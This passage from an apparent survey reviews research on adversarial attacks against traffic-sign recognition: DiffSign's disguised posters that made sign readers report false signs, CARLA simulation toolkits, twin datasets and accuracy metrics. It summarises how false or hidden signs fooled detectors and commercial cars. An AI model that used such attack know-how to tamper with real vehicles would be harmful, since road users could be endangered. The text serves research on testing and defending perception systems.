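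Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) described an early example of an appearing attack in *DARTS*. They altered company logos and blank coloured discs until a classifier of German signs reported a sign of their choice, averaging the loss over random changes of perspective, brightness and size. Their software used no detector network. It looked for circles in the camera image and passed them to the classifier, which had to assign each one to a type of sign. The software could discard low-confidence answers, but the classifier usually gave the altered logos high confidence.

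Sitawarin and colleagues printed two logos and two discs and drove past them at about 16 km/h. In frames where the software detected the object, the classifier reported the intended sign 52.5 percent of the time for the logos and 96.5 percent for the discs. The researchers had selected these four because they did well in simulation. Across all the examples they generated, the simulated success rates were 65 percent for logos and 19 percent for discs. The 96.5 percent figure therefore comes from the best of many attempts rather than the method's typical performance, although a real attacker could also select the best examples.

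### Overfitting the surrogate

A pattern can be tuned too closely to one model, just as it can to one view. If the two views in the numerical example were two models, the arithmetic would be the same. The pattern tuned to the first model would depend on that model's particular weights and have no effect on the second. Attacks that adjust every pixel separately are prone to this because they can fit thousands of values to one model's quirks.

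Appearing attacks seem to lose more of their effectiveness than hiding attacks when used on detectors they weren't designed for. Jia and colleagues designed both on YOLO v5 and tested them on four other detectors trained on the same Chinese signs, from straight ahead and at up to 30 metres. The hiding attack succeeded in 71 to 98 percent of frames, depending on the detector, and the appearing attack in 12 to 55 percent. (A hiding attack and a misclassification attack also worked on a 2021 production car.) Jia and colleagues attribute the weakest results to some detectors' difficulty recognising small, distant signs. Another likely reason is that a hiding attack only has to disrupt some of the cues a detector needs, whereas an appearing attack has to supply enough cues to trigger a detection, and the new detector may rely on different cues.

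### DiffSign

One way to limit overfitting is to restrict the kinds of picture the computer can produce, for example by using a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *MAGIC* (2024) describes an earlier method, the natural denoising diffusion attack (NDD), in which the attacker prompts for a stop sign that lacks a feature such as its usual shape, colour or lettering. Detectors may still identify the result as a stop sign. NDD relies on what the image model happens to draw, because it has no loss function to steer the model towards pictures that fool a detector.

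DiffSign, presented in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds that loss. It starts with a prompt for a sign that includes a disguise, such as a painted ghost. The diffusion model draws it, and the software crops out the main object, transforms it, places it in a road scene and runs the surrogate detector, YOLO v5. The software then adjusts the starting noise and part of the text input, and the diffusion model draws the picture again. Because the software never adjusts the pixels directly, the result looks like artwork instead of coloured static.

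The total loss is L = Lₛ + λL_d, where λ is a weight. The detection loss L_d measures how far the detector's scores for the wanted sign fall below its threshold, and scores above the threshold add nothing. The similarity loss Lₛ uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how poorly the picture matches the description of the disguise without the words for the real sign. In digital tests with a stop sign, removing L_d cut the success rate from 82.2 to 0.9 percent. Removing Lₛ instead raised it to 88.6 percent, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", which would reveal the disguise.

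Lettering matters more to people than to detectors. In a test with 100 people, Ma, Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs. Without the word, people recognised a stop sign in 19 percent of the pictures, while the detector reported one in 82 percent. Removing the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62 percent, and removing the colour reduced it to 69 percent. DiffSign exploits this difference by keeping cues that the detector uses and dropping the lettering, which people rely on most.

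Image generators have learned some signs less well than others. DiffSign's success rate for a Chinese speed limit sign was 14.6 percent when the process started from random noise. It rose to 82.5 percent when the process started from a picture of the real sign and replaced the number with something else, such as a robot.

For the physical tests, the researchers printed the patterns as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from several angles at distances of up to 30 metres. The camera had the same settings as in Baidu's Apollo driving system. YOLO v5 reported the false sign in 83.3 percent of frames overall. This white-box result is an average across two types of sign, and their rates differed greatly at night.

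| False sign reported, % of frames | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4 | 74.7 | 47.8 |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7 | 98.8 | 96.6 |

Ma, Wang and colleagues argue that even the night-time stop sign could succeed every time against a car with spatial memorisation, because the car would keep a briefly detected sign in memory. They inferred this from the frame counts and did not test it on a car at night.

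The researchers measured transfer on a sunny day with the camera directly in front of the poster. The stop-sign attack succeeded in an average of 90 percent of frames across seven detectors, including the surrogate. The success rate on the surrogate was 92 percent, so there was little sign of overfitting. Rates ranged from 64 percent for YOLO v4 to 100 percent for Faster R-CNN. On YOLO v4, the attack succeeded in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17 percent beyond 25 metres. For the 5 km/h limit, the researchers tested transfer only to Faster R-CNN, where the attack succeeded in 84 percent of frames.

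To compare the attack with earlier ones, the researchers digitally pasted each stop-sign pattern into 1,000 background photographs at random sizes and angles and ran eight detectors on the images. They also asked 121 people whether each image contained a real stop sign, and tested the patterns in a driving simulator.

| Attack | Average success on eight detectors, % | People who saw a real stop sign, % | Simulated runs with a false stop |
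|---|---|---|---|
| NDD without the word "STOP" | 15.3 | 26 | 0 of 10 |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 45.8 | 68 | 0 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 17.0 | 21 | 0 of 10 |
| DiffSign | 82.7 | 21 | 10 of 10 |

DiffSign's average is 5.4 times that of NDD without the word, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of about 3.6 times. The pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* clearly overfit to its surrogate, YOLO v3, in this test. It succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on that model, but between 0.5 and 20.4 percent of the time on the others. *Seeing isn't Believing* had reported high transfer to four other detectors, so the result may depend on the choice of models and test images.

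The human results are less favourable to DiffSign. About a fifth of participants made the same mistake as the detector and saw a real stop sign in its pictures, the same share as for *Seeing isn't Believing*. Only 41 percent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, though this was well above the 12 percent for *Seeing isn't Believing*.

DiffSign also fooled two production cars from leading brands, which the paper does not name. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 percent of passes, which is not comparable with the 83.3 percent figure because that one counts frames. The researchers placed the poster either in front of the car or to the side and drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon while a passenger watched the display. They drove away after each pass to clear the car's memory of the sign, as Wang and colleagues had done. Because one of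 the cars does not recognise stop signs, they mainly tested the 5 km/h limit, along with a "children crossing" sign on the other car. The result shows that a pattern designed on YOLO v5 can transfer to commercial sign readers in good light, but it does not show whether either car would have braked.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested braking in simulation, using the PASS security-testing platform and the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car made an unnecessary emergency stop for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs, each from a random starting position. They attribute the difference from earlier attacks to range. In physical tests with YOLO v3, DiffSign worked from up to 30 metres, while the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only from about 15, and in the simulator the detector recognised that pattern too late to affect the car's decision. Ten stops in ten runs are consistent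 with a true rate as low as about 70 percent.

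## Building simulated roads with normal and altered signs

Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether DiffSign would make a car brake, as do most researchers who study braking. On a real road, the light, the traffic and the car's exact path change from one pass to the next, so a tester can't change only the sign. Sudden stops also endanger other road users. A simulator can draw the same street twice with a different picture on the sign, and nobody gets hurt if the car ignores the sign.

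Researchers usually build simulated roads in CARLA, a free urban driving simulator from 2017. It runs on Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, and supplies towns, vehicles, pedestrians, weather and virtual sensors that researchers control with scripts. *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA* (2019) proposed using it to test altered stop signs, because researchers can replay one scenario in many conditions. The paper also notes that, for now, an attacker would find it easier to knock a sign over than to alter it.

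### How CARLA-GeAR produces an image

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024), in *CARLA-GEAR*, describe a program that generates test images in CARLA automatically. The user writes three configuration files, which set the scene, the pattern and the limits on where vehicles may appear. The program then works through these steps:

1. It loads one of CARLA's towns and puts a billboard at a fixed position.
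2. It covers the billboard with the user's pattern, or leaves it blank if the user has not supplied one.
3. It sets the random seed, the number from which the computer calculates its "random" choices.
4. It removes any vehicles and pedestrians left over from the previous image.
5. It places the car and its camera at a random position within the limits, then adds other vehicles and pedestrians in the same way.
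6. It renders the scene, which means calculating what the camera would record, and saves the image with its true labels and the exact positions of the camera and the billboard.

The program repeats the last three steps until it has enough images. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, making 50 images took about eight minutes.

A person has to mark every object in a real photograph by hand. CARLA already has a record of everything it draws, and its virtual sensors can output each pixel's object type and distance. Boxes around objects take more work because CARLA can list one for every object in the town, including those behind buildings. CARLA-GeAR therefore uses rules of thumb to estimate which objects are visible. Nesti and colleagues warn that the labels are often too detailed, which distorts the models' scores.

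CARLA-GeAR alters billboards and the backs of trucks instead of road signs. The billboard pattern measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres, almost 60 times the area of a 75 cm stop sign. A model has to read an altered sign, but it should ignore the billboard. The test therefore measures whether the pattern disrupts the model's output for the rest of the scene, such as the vehicles it detects or the distances it estimates. Nesti and colleagues suggest that a billboard could stand in for an adversarial road sign, but their results are only indirect evidence about traffic sign recognition.

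CARLA's graphics do not look quite like the photographs the networks had trained on, so the researchers adjusted three of the networks using 100 extra images from around the town. These three therefore differed slightly from the versions their developers had released. After trying five weather settings, the researchers chose clear weather at noon for the main image sets. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not trained on such conditions.

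### Designing a pattern for a simulated scene

A white-box attacker needs to know how each cell of the pattern affects each pixel of the camera's image. Unreal Engine draws the image but does not calculate this. CARLA-GeAR instead uses the positions it has saved to calculate where the billboard appears in the image. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and one corner of the billboard is 20 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right and 2 metres up. That corner appears 2,000 × 3/20 = 300 pixels to the right of the image's centre and 2,000 × 2/20 = 200 pixels above it. The same calculation for the other three corners gives the billboard's outline, and the program stretches the pattern to fit.

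Each pixel inside the outline is now a weighted average of nearby pattern cells. If a pixel takes 70 percent of its colour from one cell and 30 percent from the next, the computer can divide that pixel's effect on the loss between the two cells in the same proportion. It adds up these effects over 100 images of the blank billboard, adjusts the pattern and repeats. The finished pattern then goes back into CARLA as the billboard's surface and is rendered with the rest of the scene.

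During the design stage, however, the pattern is only pasted onto the picture, so its lighting may not match the scene. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, compared three ways of adding a pattern to a CARLA scene. A pattern pasted directly onto an image of a shaded pavement had no shadow on it. An earlier method places a green rectangle in the scene, measures how the simulator changes its colour and corrects the pasted pattern to match, but visible flaws remain. Their tool, from Intel and the research organisation MITRE, applies the pattern to the green rectangle before CARLA renders the scene, so the pattern receives the same light, shadows and reflections as other objects.

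Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran into the same problem with patches on the road. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours, and a patch designed without correcting for this did not stop the car. They tried to model the light, then switched off its effect on the patch and varied the colours slightly during the design. The new patch stopped the car in all three runs, but sun and shade no longer affected how it looked.

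Pasting can also make patches seem more effective than they are at steep angles. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side. The printed patches fooled the classifier in 0.2 percent of these photographs, whereas pasted versions of the same patches fooled it in 60 percent. A pasted pattern can stay clear and complete where a printed one would be hard to make out.

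*UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) changes the object's surface within the simulated scene instead of pasting on a flat rectangle. The software copies the Unreal Engine scene into Mitsuba, a renderer that can calculate how a change to a surface alters the image. In each round, Unreal Engine renders the scene and the model under attack produces its output. Mitsuba then traces the loss back to the object's surface, and the software puts the revised surface into the Unreal Engine scene for the next round. This also works for curved objects, which a flat rectangle cannot represent.

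### Simulators that alter the signs

The face of a sign in CARLA is part of a ready-made object, so changing it takes extra work. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) compiled CARLA and Unreal Engine from source code to reach the stop sign's files. They exported the sign's face as an ordinary image, edited it in a drawing program and linked the sign to the new version. They then built a separate copy of the simulator for each altered sign. They note that attaching a sticker to the sign object is quicker, since the sticker can carry any image.

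The five patterns on the altered stop signs imitate designs from earlier papers, including RP2. The detector's score for the normal stop sign was 75 percent, and all five patterns lowered it. Because the designs came from work on other models, the experiment is closer to a transfer test than to a white-box attack.

*CARLA-based Adversarial Attack Assessment on Autonomous Vehicles* (Lan, Choong and colleagues, 2024) describes CARLA-A3, a toolkit that automates more of the process. Its five modules set up the scene and weather, generate the pattern, render it on the sign, run the detector and score the result. In one demonstration, the team repeated a scene with patterns from four attack methods. In another, they repeated it in different weather with a clean and an adversarial stop sign. A design like this lets a tester replace the detector without changing the rest of the test.

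*Adversarial Simulator* uses Unreal Engine without CARLA. Its main map has several parallel test tracks in the same environment, and a sign-reading network from NVIDIA's DRIVE development kit for carmakers processes the video. Attacks that worked on still scenes did not have the same effect from a moving vehicle, and daylight made a large difference. Some barely noticeable changes still stopped the network from identifying certain signs at all. The network is a more relevant target than most academic detectors because carmakers use the kit it comes from, but it is not a complete production system.

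### Twin datasets

Twin datasets are two sets of simulated images that are identical except for the alteration. CARLA-GeAR makes them by running the same configuration twice with the same seed and changing only the picture on the surface, so the car, traffic and pedestrians appear in the same places both times. Each of its ready-made collections contains the following sets.

| Set | Images | Pattern on the surface | Purpose |
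|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | None | To design the pattern |
| Validation | 50 | None | To check it during the design |
| Attack test | 50 | Designed for one model | To measure the attack |
| Random test | 50 | Random | Control |
| Normal test | 50 | None | Control |

The three test sets share a seed. The *CARLA-GeAR* page of RETIS, the Italian laboratory that developed the tool, describes the two controls as "clones" of the attack set and offers collections for ten scenes.

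Suppose a detector finds the sign in 30 of 50 normal images and 24 of 50 altered ones, a drop of 12 percentage points. If the two sets came from separate drives rather than a shared seed, the altered set might contain more distant or half-hidden signs. The standard error of the drop, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be about 10 points, so chance alone could easily explain the drop.

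With twins, the tester can compare the images pair by pair. Suppose the detector finds 7 signs only in the normal image and 1 only in the altered image, and gives the same result for both images in the other 42 pairs. The drop is still 12 points, but its standard error is √(7 + 1 − 6²/50)/50, or about 5 points. The error is smaller because both sets contain the same views, so differences in difficulty between views no longer add to it.

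Testing the normal twin also reveals failures that the attack did not cause. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) extended the UNDREAM approach and moved CARLA's towns and objects to a newer version of Unreal Engine. They tested 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack, and a tester with only the attacked images would have counted all 14 as successful attacks. In the ten remaining cases that involved a stop sign, the attack pushed the detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, below 0.5 in three and noticeably lowered it in eight.

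The random pattern shows whether the optimisation made any difference. In another of the ALLUDE tests, a fixed camera filmed a car with various patterns on its bodywork. The unaltered car had a detection score of 1.00 every time. At noon, the random pattern also scored 1.00, while the optimised one scored zero. At dusk, the random pattern scored only 0.10, and at night both patterns scored zero. Anyone comparing only the optimised pattern with the plain car at night would have credited the attacker's design with an effect that random colours also had.

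### A test set of 2,400 images

To study signs under controlled conditions, a tester can replace the random camera positions with a grid. The table shows one possible plan.

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Stop, no entry, 30 km/h, 50 km/h | 4 |
| Appearance | Normal, worn, random stickers, optimised stickers, optimised poster | 5 |
| Distance | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres | 6 |
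| Angle | Straight ahead, and 15 and 30 degrees to either side | 5 |
| Lighting | Noon, overcast, dusk, night | 4 |

The full grid has 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 images. One of the five sign appearances is normal, so 480 images show normal signs and 1,920 show altered ones. Each normal image has four altered twins. To measure the effect of the optimised stickers at 40 metres, the tester compares 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 images with their 80 normal twins. At CARLA-GeAR's speed, generating the whole set would take six to seven hours.

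The 2,400 images are not independent tests. For example, all 120 images of the stop sign with optimised stickers show the same stickers on the same street. The tester can learn a good deal from them about the effects of distance and light, but very little about whether a different set of stickers would work, or whether the same set would work on another street. The tester could add more streets and patterns, but the number of images would grow quickly. Using five streets and three kinds of weather would increase it from 2,400 to 36,000.

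Phute and colleagues chose 100 of ALLUDE's 5,400 possible combinations of settings so that each setting of each factor came up about equally often. A sample like this can show the average effect of each factor, but it was too small to show how factors combine, for example whether an attack fails only when long range and fog occur together. The type of object mattered most, followed by the camera's path. Attacks succeeded in 78 percent of cases with a fixed, raised camera but in only 20 percent when the camera flew past the object. The weather had no clear effect, but the researchers had optimised each pattern for the weather in which they tested it, which an attacker who leaves a sticker on a sign cannot do.

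### Closed-loop tests

In a test on stored images, every model receives the same images regardless of its output, which makes such sets suitable for comparing models. In a closed-loop test, the software drives the simulated car, so its decisions change what the camera records next. A car that brakes after one uncertain detection collects more images of the sign, from closer up, and has more chances to correct a mistake. Two closed-loop runs with the same seed begin identically but diverge as soon as the car behaves differently. Testers therefore compare outcomes, such as where the car stopped, instead of individual frames.

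*Dynamic Deception* (2026) runs model-level and system-level tests in CARLA, using pedestrians whose shirts carry patterns meant to make the car detect a stop sign. The model-level test counts what the detector reports, regardless of steering or braking, while the system-level test examines what the car does.

Some of the first closed-loop experiments altered the road surface. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted one or two black lines on simulated roads in CARLA and had an end-to-end network drive over them. They wanted the car to crash or leave its lane, but if a search program counted only crashes, a near miss would score the same as no effect. They therefore scored each pattern by how much it changed the steering, or by how far the car strayed from its path in a baseline run on the clean road.

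Each run took 20 to 40 seconds, too long to try every possible pair of lines, so Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation. In this method, a statistical model predicts the score of each untried pattern and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries the pattern with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, f(δ) − y)], where f(δ) is the uncertain score of pattern δ and y is the best score so far. If y is 10, a pattern with a near-certain score of 11 has an expected improvement of 1. A pattern with a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 5 has an expected improvement of about 1.5, so the program tries it first.

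Right turns were the easiest to disrupt, and driving straight was the hardest. Some lines made the car take a route the attacker chose, such as turning left instead of right. The researchers' analysis of the network suggested that it partly mistook the lines for a kerb or barrier. A follow-up paper, *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020), added rectangles to recorded CARLA video in a way that let the researchers calculate the effect of each change, much as CARLA-GeAR does with billboards. They found this method far more effective than Bayesian optimisation.

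Romano Martinez and colleagues ran a closed-loop test with a stop sign. Their simulated car drove at 85 km/h until the detector's confidence in the sign passed a threshold, then braked at a constant rate. The car stopped about 4 metres before the normal sign, but about 10 metres past the sign altered with the most effective of the five patterns.

The detector eventually recognised the altered sign, since the car did brake. Assuming constant braking, the car stopped 14.6 metres further on because the brakes came on 14.6 metres later, a delay of about 0.6 seconds at that speed. At half the speed, a car needs only a quarter of the distance to brake, so detection at the same point would have left it enough room to stop before the sign. The failure therefore depended on the approach speed as well as the pattern, which still images could not have shown. The researchers give only one stopping position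 for each condition, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

A closed-loop test can also show that an attack that succeeds against a model alone has no effect on the car. Wong and colleagues tested three complete driving programs other teams had entered in a public CARLA competition, without changing their code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer the car off course changed the direction predicted by the neural networks in two of the programs, but the cars stayed in their lanes because other parts of the software, such as rules based on GPS position, overrode the networks.

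Closed-loop tests need baseline runs for the same reason that image sets need normal twins. In *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025) digitally changed the camera's images as the car drove. The car collided in over 60 percent of urban runs and over 95 percent of motorway runs, compared with 12 and 3 percent without an attack. The attack is less practical than the simulation suggests, because even the fastest method would have to be 60 times faster to keep up with a real car. Altered signs avoid this problem because the attacker computes the pattern before printing it.

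Other platforms connect CARLA to other simulators or to physical vehicles. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) combines it with SUMO, which simulates traffic, and Artery, which simulates radio messages between vehicles. A shared clock synchronizes the three programs, and a single file describes the whole scenario. The attacks corrupt lidar data, forge messages or give the car a false GPS position, but none involves a road sign. If testers added altered signs, they might use the framework to find out whether a false position could prevent a map check from catching a misread sign. *MetAdv* (2025) links CARLA to physical vehicles, which can carry out the simulator's control commands.

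### Streets rebuilt from real images

Artists made CARLA's towns, which Nesti and colleagues consider too limited to represent the variety of real streets. An alternative is to reconstruct a real place from photographs. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. A computer adjusts the position, size, colour and transparency of the blobs until the cloud matches the photographs. It can then draw the scene from viewpoints that the photographs don't include.

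AdvScene uses this method to test adversarial patches. Yuan and Zhang photograph a real object from many sides, reconstruct the scene and design a patch for one of the views. They then add the patch to the cloud, but because they know how it looks from only one direction, many arrangements of blobs would seem right, including some that float in front of the sign. To prevent this, the software fits a flat plane to the front of the object, places new blobs on it and limits how far they can move away. It also penalises changes to the rest of the scene. The software can then render matching images from two versions of the scene, one with the patch and one without.

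Yuan and Zhang applied the method to 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo's public data. They also tested printed patches on seven objects, three of them road signs. The overall success rate was almost the same in renderings as in photographs, but beyond three metres it was higher in the renderings. Three metres is a short range for testing sign recognition, because a car has to read signs from tens of metres away. The method also assumes a mostly static scene, and the tests did not vary the weather.

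A closed-loop test also needs moving traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 15 real junctions in CARLA, along with 800 traffic situations recorded by roadside sensors. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car under test does. If a false stop sign made that car brake hard, the vehicle behind would not respond, and the test could not show whether a real driver would have avoided a collision. *Apollo World* (2026) reconstructs city blocks from several drives through the same streets and fills them with traffic that reacts to the car, so the car can drive continuously within the reconstructed area.

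## Comparing perception models on accuracy and robustness

With twin datasets, a tester can measure each model's accuracy on normal signs and on altered versions of the same signs. Suppose two classifiers each receive 500 normal signs and their 500 altered twins. Model A correctly reads 490 normal signs and 305 altered ones, while Model B correctly reads 470 and 390. Which model is better depends on the score the tester uses and on who or what alters the signs.

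### Scores for classifiers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered signs that a model reads correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it reads correctly under a stated set of alterations. For n signs,

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ min 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ], with the minimum taken over every alteration a in the set

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for picture xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and a(xᵢ) is the altered picture. 1[ ] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Because of the minimum, a sign counts only if the model reads it correctly under every alteration in the set. If a model correctly reads 80 percent of signs with stickers and 80 percent with shadows, its robust accuracy against both lies between 60 and 80 percent, depending on how many of the same signs it misreads in both cases. Many papers report each alteration separately,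 which gives higher figures.

Each sign in the example has one alteration. Model A has a clean accuracy of 98 percent and a robust accuracy of 61 percent, and model B has a clean accuracy of 94 percent and a robust accuracy of 78 percent.

Researchers who design attacks usually report the attack success rate instead. When each trial is a single image,

attack success rate = altered images with the intended effect / altered images tested

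The same experiment can produce different figures depending on what the researcher counts. Model B misreads 110 of the 500 altered signs, or 22 percent. It had already misread 30 of them before they were altered. Excluding those 30 leaves 80 errors out of 470, or 17 percent, assuming that no alteration turned a wrong answer into a right one. If the attacker wanted the model to read a 50 km/h limit and it did so 30 times, the targeted success rate is 6 percent of all 500 signs.

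*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) uses the targeted success rate and points out its weakness. The rate can be zero even when the model's accuracy is also zero, because the model may misread every sign as something other than the attacker's target.

All of these scores count each image as a separate trial, whereas the system-level measures SysHA and SysAA count a car's whole encounter with a sign as one.

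### Accuracy against robustness

If a share p of the signs on the road is altered, model A reads 98 − 37p percent of all signs correctly and model B reads 94 − 16p percent. These rates are equal when 21p = 4, so model A is more accurate overall until about 19 percent of signs are altered, and deliberate attacks are unlikely ever to be that common.

The average applies only if signs are altered at random, but an attacker chooses which sign to alter. For a car approaching that sign, the relevant figures are 61 and 78 percent, however rare attacks are elsewhere. Even these figures may be too high, because the attacker can test a pattern on several signs beforehand and use it where it works best.

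Model B makes fewer errors than model A on altered signs (22% against 39%) but more on normal signs (60 in 1,000 against 20), so which is safer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that one sign in a thousand is altered and that an error on it does k times as much harm as an ordinary error. The expected harm per thousand signs is then about 20 + 0.39k for model A and 60 + 0.22k for model B, so B is safer only if k is above about 235. k could conceivably be that large, since many ordinary errors last for only a frame or two and an attacker would probably pick a stop sign at a busy junction. But accuracy figures don't measure harm, so it is better to report both accuracies than to combine them.

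Real models can differ even more sharply. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested two ordinary classifiers, the classification version of YOLOv5 and ViT-small, on German signs with computed shadows. ViT-small is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. It read 96.2 percent of normal signs correctly, compared with 94.9 percent for YOLOv5, but only 23.1 percent of shadowed signs, compared with 55.8 percent for YOLOv5. By the same arithmetic as above, ViT-small has the higher average accuracy only if fewer than about 4 percent of signs carry such a shadow.

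### Margins of error

With 500 images, each percentage has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the measured share and n is the number of images. On altered signs, this gives 3.6 percentage points for model B's 78 percent and 4.3 points for model A's 61 percent. If the two models had seen separate sets of images, the margin on the difference between them would be 5.6 points, well below the 17-point gap. The 4-point gap on normal signs also exceeds its margin of 2.4 points.

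Models with similar accuracy should be compared on the same images. Suppose a model C reads 75 percent of the altered signs, 3 points fewer than B. If B and C were tested on separate sets of 500 images, the margin on that difference would be about 5.3 points, and C could easily be the better model. If both are tested on the same 500 images, the tester can set aside every image on which they agree, because those images show only how hard the test set is. Suppose B alone reads 25 of the signs and C alone reads 10. The formula for twin images in the previous section then gives a standard error of √(25 + 10 − 15²/500)/500, or 1.2 points, and a margin of 2.3 points, which is smaller than B's 3-point lead.

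If all 500 altered signs carry the same sticker, these margins don't cover the uncertainty about how the models would do with another one.

### Scores for detectors

A detector can miss signs and can also report signs that do not exist, so it needs at least two scores. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

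recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of signs missed. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right label and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

When an engineer lowers the detector's confidence threshold, it finds more signs but also reports more false ones. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds with one number. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence and, in the simplest version, calculates

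AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall of the k highest-ranked boxes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all types of object.

For example, suppose there are four stop signs and a detector returns four boxes. From highest to lowest confidence, the boxes are correct, correct, false and correct, so the detector misses one sign. Recall rises by a quarter at each correct box, where the precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69. If the false box had the highest confidence, AP would be 0.48. Adding twenty false boxes at the bottom of the original ranking would leave AP at 0.69, but a car with a low confidence threshold would detect twenty more nonexistent signs.

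mAP therefore mixes up errors that have different consequences for a car. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, published with a toolkit for testing models against attacks, list the errors separately. The table shows the results for a street-level CARLA test with a camera-only detector and no defence. Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch are two methods of designing a pattern.

| Score | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
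|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Real objects missed, % | 16 | 32 | 40 |
| Real objects given a wrong label, % | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Invented objects per image | 4.1 | 4.8 | 42.6 |

Robust DPatch lowered mAP by only 0.07 but doubled the number of objects the detector missed. Adversarial Patch lowered mAP much further. It caused only a few more misses than Robust DPatch but multiplied false detections by ten. Neither attack changed the share of wrong labels, so a test that measured only misclassification would have shown no effect.

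A second detector, which also received depth information, missed fewer objects and detected fewer nonexistent ones, but gave wrong labels about as often. Its mAP was 0.90 without an attack and 0.50 under Adversarial Patch. Under that attack, it missed 21 percent of the objects and detected 22.6 nonexistent ones per image. These evaluations cover general object detection and use only 20 images per street-level test, so they are better evidence for counting each type of error separately than for the robustness of any sign reader.

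For signs, the three counts (missed, invented and misread) correspond to hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks, and they need different denominators. A tester can divide missed and misread signs by the number of real signs. Invented signs have no such total, so the tester has to count them per image or per kilometre, preferably on roads without the sign in question. Raising a model's confidence threshold removes invented signs but also makes the model miss real ones, so a model can look robust to appearing attacks just because its threshold is high. A fair comparison uses the thresholds the models would have in a car.

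### Weather, dirt and attackers

A model that copes with rain and dirt may still fail against an attacker. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) built a large test of conditions not designed to cause errors. They took 49 real and 49 simulated driving videos, each of 300 frames, and added 12 kinds of disturbance, such as rain, snow, haze, blur, darkness and a dirty lens, at five levels of severity. At the first level, people could see the signs as well as before, and at the fifth they could hardly see the small and distant ones. Haze was not added to the simulated videos. The full set has 5,733 videos, including the unaltered ones, so the same drive appears with and without each disturbance.

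Temel and colleagues compared the four best entries in a 2017 competition. The winner had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32 over the whole test. Severe conditions lowered precision by an average of 0.17 and recall by 0.28. The detectors are now old, and their scores would not carry over to current ones. The scoring rule was also lenient about position. It divided the overlap by the area of the smaller box, so a tiny box anywhere inside a sign would pass.

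For weather, an average is a sensible summary. If a model reads 95 percent of signs in clear air and 70 percent in fog, and fog is present 2 percent of the time, it reads 94.5 percent overall. A tester can get the 2 percent from weather records. No equivalent record exists for attacks, and an attacker who reads the published results can concentrate on the alteration with the lowest score. Robust accuracy therefore takes the minimum over the alterations. A low score at the fifth level of fog is also a different kind of failure from misreading a sign that any driver could read.

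Stickers combine the two problems, since a sticker covers part of the sign whatever is printed on it. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) separated the effects by testing plain black and white squares alongside optimised patches. An image generator produced the patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. The researchers attached each one to a stop sign in front of a small stationary robot car and recorded its YOLOv5 detector's confidence for 15 seconds, at distances from 30 to 90 centimetres.

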